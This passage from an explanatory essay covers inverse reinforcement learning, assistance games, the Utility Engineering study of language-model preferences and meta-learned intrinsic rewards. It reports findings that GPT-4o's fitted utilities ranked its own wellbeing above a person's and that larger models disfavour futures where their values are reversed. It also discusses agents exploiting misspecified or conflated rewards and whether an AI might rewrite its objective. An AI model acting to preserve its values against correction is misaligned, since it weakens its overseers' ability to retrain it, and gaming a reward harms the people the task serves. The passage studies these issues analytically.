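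This works only if the courier chooses as the formula assumes. Skalse calls such an assumption, which links a person's reward function to what the person does, a behavioural model. Every IRL method needs one. The usual models assume optimal choice, with or without some noise. He notes that a true account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so any practical model will be wrong somewhere. He asks whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

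A wrong assumption about how much the courier discounts the future is enough to make the inferred lawn penalty wrong. Suppose his discount factor is γ = 0.9 and his true lawn penalty is 3, incurred on his first step. His discounted step penalties total about 4.10 on the lawn and 6.13 on the path. Adding the lawn penalty brings the lawn total to 7.10, so he takes the path. Software that assumes γ = 1 would infer from the same trip that his lawn penalty is above 4, which excludes the true value. Nothing in the recording of that trip would reveal the error.

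Skalse's thesis works out exactly which reward functions behaviour cannot distinguish under each of the common behavioural models. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person may depart from the model before the inference fails. These results concern the models rather than particular algorithms, so they still apply to better software based on the same model. Skalse doubts that anyone will fully remove either the ambiguity or the errors caused by a wrong model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

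### Values or mistakes

Psychologists could presumably make the behavioural model more accurate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether software could learn the model from behaviour along with the reward. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The software has access only to the resulting policy, p(R).

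Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. The courier on his path could be a competent man who cares about the grass, a man who wants nothing and follows paths mechanically, or a man who longs to trample the lawn but always chooses the action that least satisfies that desire. Sending him to more gardens doesn't help, because each description can be extended to cover whatever he does there.

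Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very short, since each can be built from the policy with a line or two of extra code:

- the planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
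- that same pair with both signs reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and the reward function pays −1 for following the policy

If any planner p and reward R together explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that minimises where p maximises. The program for the second pair is hardly any longer, so simplicity gives almost no grounds for choosing between what a person values and its exact opposite.

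Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible description of a person is *more* complex than the absurd ones. A sensible description must record, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They added that people disagree about which choices count as irrational, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple recipe.

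This part of the case is weaker. If people do work by planning towards things they want, a description of that planning can be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The absurd pairs start from the finished policy, so they could never be much shorter than the shortest description that generates it. Similar reasoning would suggest that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which few of them would accept. This objection is weaker against the sign-reversed pair. A strict ranking by length might still put the version without the minus signs first, but only by a margin that depends on the programming language.

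On their account, the software needs a "normative assumption" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake, and it can't get one from observation. People judge each other's aims and errors every day and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Someone would have to identify these and write them down, or get them into the software another way.

### Means mistaken for ends

Even a fully rational person's goals are hard to infer from their behaviour, because most of what people do is a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them but eat them to be healthy, so the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.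 In the second case, they call health a terminal (or final) goal and vegetables an instrumental one.

In their terms, a learned reward function conflates the two when it pays for being in a state from which good things are likely to follow, as well as for the good things themselves. If r is the person's reward for each state and V the value of being there, the learned function is, up to shifting and rescaling,

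(1 − β) r + β V

where β measures the degree of conflation. They built a small example to show that even a slight β can be disastrous. It has three states. The agent waits a long time in the first, where the reward is 0. It passes through the second, where the reward is −1, to the third, where the reward is a large number M, and then has to start again.

Suppose someone waits on a quay for a boat, endures a rough crossing and then spends a day on an island. The wait averages 100 days and earns nothing, the crossing takes a day and earns −1, and the day on the island earns 100. A full cycle therefore takes 102 days and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose the learned reward gives the boat 5 instead of −1, because the person was always keen to board it. Under the learned reward, an agent earns about 1.03 a day by completing the cycle and 5 a day by staying on the boat forever. It therefore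 stays on the boat, where the person's true reward is −1 every day, the worst result possible.

A conflated reward is given again for every step the agent spends in a promising state, so it can encourage the agent to stay there instead of following the human's route. The birdbath points only guide the courier along the route, because he loses them when he leaves and gets no more by staying.

Standard reward learning can produce this outcome. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, but people also care about the state in which it ends. Marklund and colleagues suppose that a judge adds the value of the final state to the rewards along the way. If every comparison is between two single moves from the same starting state, the starting reward cancels and only the values of the end states differ. They prove that,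 with unlimited data, the fitted reward function is then V plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of r and V.

The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit the best states but can often revisit some promising but unpleasant state. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly, and they leave a general theorem to future work.

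### Rewards a person can read

Ziebart's taxi model had 22 weights that anyone could inspect. Later systems replaced these with neural networks, which can represent much more but are hard to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward function readable again by having a language model write it from demonstrations as a short Python program.

The software starts with recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, and the language model drafts a set of candidate programs. Each program's fitness score measures how well it assigns high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the other states. The software gives the language model the code of promising programs, along with states they scored wrongly, and the language model writes revised versions. Only the programs with the highest fitness scores go on to the next round. An ordinary reinforcement learning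 algorithm then trains a policy on the best program. The software adds the states this policy visits to the negative examples, and the search can begin again.

On four simulated robots, GRACE's policies came fairly close to policies trained directly on the true reward. With one language model, GRACE scored 6,085 on a four-legged robot. Training on the true reward scored 6,239, and an established imitation method given 200 demonstrations scored 5,521. On a humanoid robot, the imitation method did better than GRACE, scoring 6,521 to 5,921. Recovering each reward took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

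If the robot had such a program, the household could read it, see whether it rewards keeping off the grass or merely being on paving stones, and correct it. They would need their own knowledge of what they want, because the fitness score can't separate the two as long as every recorded trip follows the paving. The language model may contribute similar knowledge, because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why. If so, it would be supplying some of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, though nobody chose them or wrote them down.

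### Assistance games

All of these methods infer a reward function and then use it for training or planning as though it were certain. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed keeping the uncertainty, in a method they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Problems of this type are now known as assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both are scored by the person's reward function. The robot knows this, but only the person knows what the function is, so the robot starts with a probability for each candidate function.

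Suppose the robot at the garden gate thinks the household's lawn penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Crossing the lawn returns −5 before the penalty, and the expected penalty is 5, so the expected return is −10. The path is better, at −9. The robot could also ask the household what the penalty is, which lowers its return by 1. If the answer is 0, it crosses the lawn for −5, and if the answer is 10, it takes the path for −9. These average −7, so asking has an expected return of −8. That is the highest of the three, so the robot asks, even though no programmer wrote a rule requiring it to.

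The designers fixed this robot's objective, which is to score well on the household's reward function, whatever that is. The robot learns about that function, but its objective doesn't change, so "an AI that learns its reward function" is a misleading description. Its question was worth asking only because it was uncertain about the household's reward function. If it had been sure that the penalty was 0, it would have crossed the lawn without asking, even if it was wrong.

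People also have a reason to behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. The courier might walk conspicuously round the edge of the grass to teach the robot, even though this is a poor way to deliver a parcel. That can make his behaviour more informative, but only if the robot expects him to be teaching. The robot still needs a model of his behaviour, so it still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that the wrong model may make it confident of the wrong reward. A robot that could influence the answers it gets would raise further difficulties.

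### Turning the method on language models

The demonstrator in IRL does not have to be human. A language model seems a convenient subject because researchers can collect its answers to thousands of questions and, if its weights are available, compute the exact probability of each answer.

It is too easy to find a reward that fits a language model's behaviour perfectly. If the reward for a reply in Ziebart's formula is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply, then exp(reward) is that probability, Z is 1, and the formula reproduces the model's behaviour exactly. This works even for a network with random weights that outputs gibberish. The reward resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. The expression β log(π/ρ) from direct preference optimisation is also of this kind, but measured relative to a starting model. An inferred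 reward is informative about a language model only if it has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are choices to explain and predicts choices that it was not fitted to.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a test that meets both conditions, although it isn't strictly IRL because it used stated preferences instead of observed behaviour. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

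They then fitted a utility function. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted probability of preferring x to y is

P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If a model picks x 80 per cent of the time, the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.84. That makes 1,000 numbers to explain nearly 125,000 possible pairs, of which the researchers queried a selection.

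Larger models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices on held-out pairs more accurately. Larger models also gave fewer circular answers, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1 per cent. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the trend might be different today.

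Besides testing for a consistent ranking, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate gambles. The larger the model, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the average utility of the possible results. They also wrote 20 small scenarios in which some situations make a good ending more likely than others do. Larger models tended to value those situations more. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models were responding to the likely consequences.

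Some of the rankings were unpleasant. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied trading about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and placed the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers did not ask the model for exchange rates, but calculated them by fitting a curve, a·ln N + b, to its utilities for N lives in each country.

### How far the answers depend on the question

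The prompt may create the preferences. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time when averaged over both orders, and the method reasonably records indifference. But suppose a model picks x every time x comes first and 60 per cent of the time when x comes second. The method records an 80 per cent preference for x, whereas asking in only one order would have given either 100 or 60 per cent.

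Mazeika and colleagues reply that human judgements also vary with framing, and that this is why they use probabilities. They also report that larger models are more consistent across variations of the same comparison. If the answers depended only on the order of the options, a single ranking would not predict so many of them.

Swapping the order doesn't address the rest of the prompt. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to rate two lives equally, so its answers record even a slight preference that it would never act on, and the exchange-rate calculation can turn many slight preferences into a striking ratio. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They take the exchange rates as evidence of values that direct questions miss. The two prompts may also elicit different behaviour, with neither giving better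 evidence of what the model values.

The researchers partly checked the fitted utilities with free-form questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities carry over to a different format to some extent but fail to predict many answers. Naming a painting also doesn't show that a model would give something up to act on its preference.

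### What a good fit leaves open

Even if none of these worries applied, a perfect fit wouldn't show that utilities produced the ranking, because any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list can be turned into numbers. Somebody who printed the 500 outcomes in order and always picked the higher one would fit a utility function perfectly, though the printed list contains no utilities. A language model could also rank outcomes by predicting what a decent person, or a typical AI character in its training text, would say. The results on gambles don't exclude this, because a good prediction of a sensible person's answers would respect probabilities too.

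Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to test whether anything inside the models corresponds to the utilities. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity inside a network, trained to predict some quantity. Their probes predicted an outcome's utility from the model's internal representation of its description, and in larger models they came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted from behaviour.

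This is better evidence than the fit alone, and the researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility. But a probe can find information that a network doesn't use to make its choices. For example, a model might represent how pleasant most people would find an event, and a probe could detect that even if it had no effect on what the model chose. Researchers could test for an effect by changing the representation directly and checking whether the choices change to match.

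Even if a utility function did drive a model's choices, it would not be a reward function in the sense of the rule used in training. Mazeika and colleagues write that a reward model fitted to human feedback should not be conflated with the language model's own values. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, for example, need not appear in any reward that OpenAI used.

The fit also doesn't show that a model chose its values. The utilities of different models became more alike with scale, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data, which the models didn't choose. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and this reduced its political bias, including in scenarios outside the training set. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, although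 the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist being changed. A preference for keeping one's values could have come from the same training data as the other preferences.

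## An intrinsic reward learned across many training lifetimes

Reward modeling and inverse reinforcement learning both fit a reward function to evidence about people. Designers can also choose a reward function because the agents trained on it do best by a separate standard, even if nobody wants the things it rewards.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this idea into a precise problem. They borrowed the idea from biology. Evolution probably made animals enjoy play and exploration because these helped their ancestors reproduce.

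### The optimal reward problem

The designer starts with a fitness function F, which gives a score to everything that happens in an agent's life. Let h(r, e) be the record of one life, in which an agent learns from reward function r in environment e. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[ F( h(r, e) ) ]

The average runs over a fixed collection of environments. The formula contains two nested searches. The agent searches during its life for behaviour that earns a lot of r, and the designer searches between lives for the r whose agents score well on F. Here, F is the outer objective and r is the meta-learned intrinsic reward.

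F would be the best choice for r if an agent could immediately find the best behaviour for any reward function, provided F can be written as a sum of rewards. But real agents learn slowly and remember little, and their lifetimes end before they have tried everything, so a different reward can make up for some of these limits.

Suppose the delivery robot now works indoors, in a house of 20 rooms, and every parcel is for a person in one of them. Each lifetime has a new house and lasts 1,000 trips, and the outer objective is the number of parcels delivered. If the robot is rewarded only with 1 per delivery, it wanders and needs 400 trips to learn where the recipient is. It then succeeds on 90 per cent of the remaining 600 trips and makes 540 deliveries. With an added bonus of 0.1 for entering a room for the first time, it needs only 50 trips to find the recipient and makes 855 deliveries. With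 a bonus of 2 for every room it hasn't entered that day, it tours the house all day and makes only 200 deliveries.

The outer loop therefore keeps the bonus of 0.1, though nobody in the house wanted the rooms inspected. The bonus would not help a robot that came with a floor plan showing the recipient's room, so the best reward function depends on the agent's limitations as well as on the task.

The outer loop also inherits every fault in the outer objective. If the objective counts only parcels delivered, and robots deliver more by crossing a household's lawn, the outer loop will select a reward function that leads them across it. More searching won't correct this, because the objective doesn't measure whether the household minds.

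### Hunger, thirst and boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 6 by 6 squares, with barriers dividing it into four rooms. Their agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest value.

In one experiment, food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. An agent that ate stopped being hungry for one time step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink.

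The reward function could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so it consisted of four numbers. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations, each over lives of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

- hungry and thirsty: −0.05
- hungry but not thirsty: −0.01
- thirsty but not hungry: 1.0
- neither: 0.5

An agent trained on this reward learns to avoid being thirsty while hungry, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The difference between the first two numbers, 0.04, was close to the ideal penalty for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer but left it too little time to eat.

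The most obvious reward function, which gives a positive reward when the agent is fed and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent explored too little. Its estimates all start near zero, so if ordinary steps carry a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it tries the others. A reward that is never negative doesn't encourage exploration in this way. If they are right, the best reward values work partly because of a quirk of the learning algorithm that has nothing to do with food or water.

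The other experiment used two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step, while the box was half open. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. It also gave a higher reward for having eaten with both boxes open than with one open.

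Agents trained on this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared in the boxes, they immediately ate at nearly their full rate, whereas agents rewarded for eating still had to learn that boxes could contain food. An observer of the first half would say that the first group was playing, or curious about boxes. The outer loop had selected this behaviour because it helped the agents get food later, but the agents had no information about that benefit.

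In these experiments, the reward function captures what is true in every environment, such as that water is useful. Each agent learns its value function from scratch, and that function captures what is true only in the agent's own environment, such as which corner the water is in.

### Following a reward's effect through learning

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a list. A neural network has far too many parameters for this, so later researchers used meta-gradients, which estimate how a slight change to each of the reward function's parameters would affect the outer objective.

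Let η stand for the parameters of the reward function, θ for the policy's weights before an update and θ′ for the weights after it. The intrinsic reward affects the update, and the new weights affect the agent's performance J on the task. By the chain rule of calculus,

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ · dθ′/dη

Suppose η is the robot's bonus for entering new rooms and θ is a single number. A higher θ makes the robot enter unfamiliar rooms more often. On the trips it has just made, one more point of bonus would have raised θ′ by 0.2. Each extra unit of θ′ adds 5 deliveries, so an extra point of bonus adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 delivery, and the algorithm raises the bonus. Once the robot has found the recipient, further exploration wastes time, and an extra unit of θ′ might reduce deliveries by 5. The product is then 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so the algorithm lowers the bonus.

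*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied this to agents learning a single task. The policy trained on the task's reward plus a learned intrinsic reward, and the intrinsic reward trained on the task's reward alone. On all 15 Atari games tested, agents with the learned reward did better than agents without it, by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favours the method because, for each game, the researchers reported the best of 24 settings of two extra parameters, while the ordinary agents ran on default settings.

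The researchers tuned less in their tests on five simulated robots, where the task's reward arrived only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of the robots and worsened the performance of the fifth, which had four legs. They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. A learned reward can therefore replace the task's reward in training, at least while an outer loop with access to the task's reward keeps adjusting it.

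### Learning a reward over whole lifetimes

The 2018 method adjusts a reward function to suit one agent during one training run. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the 2009 problem of finding a reward function that works for a long series of agents, each starting with random weights. In their experiments, a lifetime consists of many episodes (separate attempts at the task), and the outer objective is the total task reward over the lifetime, with later rewards counting slightly less.

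Their algorithm goes as follows.

1. Give random starting values to the reward function's parameters η and to a "lifetime value function" with parameters φ.
2. Draw a task at random, create a new policy with random weights θ, and begin a lifetime.
3. Let the policy act for a few steps and then update it to earn more intrinsic reward. Do this N times (five in the experiments).
4. Update η with the meta-gradient, so that policies trained on the intrinsic reward collect more of the *task's* reward.
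5. Update φ so that the lifetime value function forecasts the remaining task reward more accurately.
6. Continue from the updated policy and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the lifetime ends.
7. Discard the policy, keep η and φ, and return to step 2. Stop when η has settled.

Step 3 is ordinary policy-gradient learning. For each action, the algorithm adds up the intrinsic rewards over the rest of the episode and makes the action more likely in proportion to that sum. The task's reward affects this update only through the intrinsic reward function, which takes the task rewards received so far as one of its inputs.

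Step 4 uses the formula

∇J(η) = E[ G · ∇log π(a|s) · ∇θ ]

where G is the task reward from this moment to the end of the lifetime. The middle term gives the change in the policy's weights that would make the chosen action a more likely in state s. The last term, taken with respect to η, gives the effect that a slightly different reward function would have had on those weights. If an action led to a good remaining lifetime, the update changes η in the direction that would have made the action more likely.

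An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of η through every policy update in the lifetime, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues trace it through only five. They also don't wait for the end of the lifetime to learn G. They add up the task rewards for the next few steps and use the lifetime value function to estimate the rest:

G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

Here r₁ to rₙ are the next n task rewards, and V is the forecast, made where the sum stops, of the task's reward across all remaining episodes. A high V can therefore make up for a poor result now when the agent learns something useful from that result.

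The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. It processes the lifetime's whole history, including states, actions and task rewards, and outputs one number per step. The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated η 200,000 times.

### Four small worlds

They tested the learned rewards in four grid worlds, averaging each result over 30 runs. Some comparison agents trained only on the task's reward, either per episode or over the lifetime. Others also received a bonus for novelty. One such bonus is larger for states the agent has rarely visited. Another, called ICM, is larger when the agent predicts the results of its actions badly.

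In *Empty Rooms*, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task's reward or the counting bonus. The learned reward encouraged an agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. The two novelty bonuses kept leading agents away from a goal they had already found, because neither bonus depends on how many goals there are.

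In *Random ABC*, three objects A, B and C kept the same values for a lifetime of 50 episodes. A could be worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An episode ended when the agent touched an object. A sensible strategy is to try A once, try C once and then stick with the better of the two. The researchers programmed this strategy by hand as an upper limit, and agents trained on the learned reward came close to it. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward led the agent to each of them in turn and then back to A, and discouraged B throughout.

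In *Key-Box*, the three values were in boxes that the agent could open only after picking up a key, and everything was in a new position each episode, giving more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task's reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as possible. Picking up the key earned no task reward, but it had been useful in every lifetime.

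In *Non-stationary ABC*, one of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap much faster than the others. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still earning the full task reward. This made the policy less settled and easier to change, but it also meant that the intrinsic reward at that moment was the opposite of what the designers wanted.

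None of the comparison agents carried anything over from earlier lifetimes, while the learned reward was trained over an enormous number of them. The results therefore show that a reward function can store useful experience, but not that learning one is an efficient way to solve a new task.

When the researchers removed the history from its inputs, the reward function did much worse, because it could no longer depend on what the agent had already tried. It also did worse in the three worlds with objects when they judged it by the return of single episodes instead of whole lifetimes. Trying A lowers the return of any episode where A turns out to be bad, so an outer objective that covers one episode penalises the experiment without counting its benefit in the next 48.

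### Giving the reward to a different agent

The previous comparison left out agents that also learn from earlier lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues added two, MAML and RL². MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt quickly, and RL² trains a policy with a memory that lasts the whole lifetime. Both perform well from the beginning because they can already move around the grid, whereas an agent with a learned reward has to learn this from scratch. RL² did better overall, but the learned reward finished ahead of MAML and at about the same level as RL².

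The learned intrinsic reward had an advantage when the agent changed. The researchers reversed the controls in Random ABC, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. Policies from MAML and RL² did badly. New agents trained on the old intrinsic reward learned the reversed controls easily, because the reward depended on where they went, not on which command took them there. The same reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although it had come from training a different kind of learner.

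Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing *what* to do and knowing *how* to do it. The test was fairly easy, since the room, the objects and the range of their values all stayed the same, and "changed dynamics" meant changed controls. It still supports treating the learned function as a real reward function, because other agents can use it.

The line between reward and policy is less clear than this suggests. The policies in these experiments carry information from one episode to the next only through their weights. The reward function has a memory that spans episodes, and its output determines when exploration should stop. Zheng and colleagues point out that the policy and the reward function can together be seen as one RL² agent with two parts. From that point of view, Random ABC is an example of a larger system learning how to collect task reward, not of an agent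 learning its goals. The system stores part of its method in a component that outputs rewards.

### What changes and what stays fixed

During a lifetime, the intrinsic reward for touching A can go from positive to negative without any change to the reward function itself. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes rewards that vary because their inputs vary from rewards that vary because something revises their parameters. When a new agent trains on a finished reward function from Zheng and colleagues, only the inputs vary. Similarly, a thermostat set to turn the heating down at night responds differently at different hours while its settings stay the same.

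The outer loop changes the parameters, but always by a rule meant to increase the lifetime task reward, which the researchers wrote. No action available to the agents could alter that objective or the code that applied it. Singh and colleagues' agents likewise could not alter their fitness function.

These experiments are good evidence that a machine can learn a useful reward function, and that the function may reward things its designers never thought of. No agent in them revised the standard by which the outer loop judged it, and the worlds had no action that would have allowed this. Anyone who argues from these results that an AI would rewrite that standard must also assume that the AI has some way to change it and that its existing goals favour doing so. An experiment could test both assumptions by giving agents an action that edits the outer objective.

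### Learning the reward without meta-gradients

Meta-gradients require calculating how every policy update depends on the reward, which takes a lot of computation and rules out updates with steps that can't be differentiated. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids this by treating the reward function as a second agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives to the policy, and its own reward is the policy's success on the task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains this second agent by trial and error, using the policy's results but no information about how the policy learns.

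The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each task had 50 variations for training and another 50 for testing, with the goal or the object in a different place. A new policy had only 4,000 steps, or eight attempts, to learn a variation. The researchers compared the learned reward with a sparse reward, given mostly for success, and with a hand-written "shaped" reward meant to give guidance at every step.

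Policies trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained with the shaped or sparse reward. Policies trained with the sparse reward learned almost nothing. The learned reward did as well on the test variations as on the training ones. During testing, its inputs included the sparse reward but not the shaped one. However, the outer loop had used the shaped reward as its objective, so hand-written guidance had already influenced the learned reward. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that learning without any such guidance is still future work.

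They also trained one reward function on ten kinds of task and tested it on five new kinds, such as pulling a lever. Success rates were much lower on the new kinds. A learned reward depends on what its training tasks had in common. The penalty for thirst, for example, depends on thirst preventing agents from eating. If thirsty agents could eat, the same penalty would send them to the water and make them miss meals.

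The black-box method is somewhat less precise because information about how the reward changes the policy must be extracted from noisy results by trial and error, while a meta-gradient includes it. Pappalardo and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly, and they ran each learned version only three times because of the computation required.

### Evolving a schedule of rewards

An evolutionary algorithm treats training as a black box too. It tests a group of candidates, keeps or combines the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four such algorithms to decide how strongly an agent should feel each of three motives at each stage of training. The total reward was

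task reward + 0.003 · (w₁ · agency + w₂ · novelty + w₃ · reactivity)

*Agency* gives a reward of 1 when the agent's action changes its position, its direction or what it carries. *Novelty* gives a smaller reward each time the agent returns to a state. *Reactivity* gives a larger reward the closer the agent is to the goal. The author wrote all three by hand, so evolution set only their weights at five points in training, 15 numbers in total. For each candidate set of weights, the software trained an agent from scratch and scored it on the task's reward alone.

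The tasks were grid worlds with keys and locked doors. On the harder one, all four algorithms found schedules with a higher average score than the task's reward alone. The best averaged 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task's reward. Scores varied a good deal over the ten runs, and this difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, treating the runs as independent. The paper gives no significance tests and says that ten runs may be too few for them.

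On the easier task, one schedule scored 0.902 and the task's reward alone scored 0.871, a difference well within the noise. Two of the algorithms found equivalent schedules that averaged 0.266, because their agents scored zero in seven of the ten runs. The search had scored every candidate with the same random seed, the number that fixes the agent's starting weights and the other random choices in its run. These schedules worked with that seed and failed with most others. This is over-optimisation in the outer loop, which used success in one particular lifetime as a proxy for success in general. The search on this task also never improved on its first group of candidates, so evolution did no better than a random draw.

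The author also wrote three schedules by hand. Equal weights scored zero on both tasks, and so did a schedule modelled on human development, with agency first, then novelty, then reactivity. The reverse order scored zero on the harder task and 0.628 on the easier one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes that the order and timing of the motives matter. The zeros may have a simpler explanation. The agent receives the three bonuses at every step, and success ends the episode, so if the bonuses are large enough, it earns more by staying near the goal than by reaching it. The person on the quay had a similar problem with a learned reward for boarding the boat. A test with much smaller equal weights would help separate the two explanations.

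All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the strongest motive. This is a modest result from two grid worlds, and the paper warns against inferring much about biology from it.

### Shaping a reward model

Language models trained on human preferences already have a learned reward function, the reward model. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposes adding a second learned term to it:

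total reward = R(x, y) + 0.3 · Φ(x, y)

In this system, called MeRLa, R is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, and Φ is the output of a small extra network trained on 64 kinds of task. Chu reports that in tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, adding Φ raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares replies, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent. The results come from a single model, so independent replication would be useful before relying on gains of this size.

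MeRLa's algorithm fits Φ to pairs of preferred and rejected replies using the Bradley–Terry formula, with two extra terms that spread out the scores and limit the form of Φ. It then freezes Φ and trains a policy, so no policy's performance ever affects Φ. In the sense used here, Φ is therefore part of a reward model, and the judges who supplied the preferences set its standard. Chu nevertheless describes MeRLa as combining a reward model with a meta-learned reward, with an inner loop that trains a policy on each task and an outer loop that improves Φ. To make Φ a meta-learned reward, Chu would have to train policies on different versions of Φ and keep the version whose policies did best.

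Chu also claims that Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, by a theorem about "potential-based" shaping. The courier's birdbath points illustrate the theorem. They made no difference to his total because he always left the birdbath and lost them again. If he could finish a trip in the birdbath, he would keep the points, and a different route might become the best one.

A language model finishes every "trip" in a different place, its completed reply. Without discounting, the word-to-word changes in potential in Chu's formula sum to the potential of the finished reply minus that of the prompt. The prompt is given, but the policy chooses the reply, so Φ can change which reply scores highest. Setting the potential of every finished reply to zero would restore the theorem, but Φ would then be the same for all replies to a prompt and could not be used to separate good replies from bad ones. Any benefit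 from ranking replies differently with Φ comes from changing what the policy is trained to do, and it carries the same risk of over-optimisation as any other reward model.

### When the outer loop learns the update rule

An outer loop can also learn parts of training other than the reward. DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, learns the update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports that the learned rule did better than human-designed algorithms on tests it had not trained on, and adds that DiscoRL discovers how an agent learns, not what motivates it.

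The distinction between learning a reward and learning an update rule is a matter of degree, because a reward affects an agent only through its update rule. Pappalardo and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the outer loop learned an advantage function that directly rates each action as better or worse than expected. An advantage applies only to the step it rates, whereas a reward also gives credit to the steps that led up to it. The learned advantages worked slightly better than the learned rewards. A complete learned update rule can also replace the calculation that uses the ratings.

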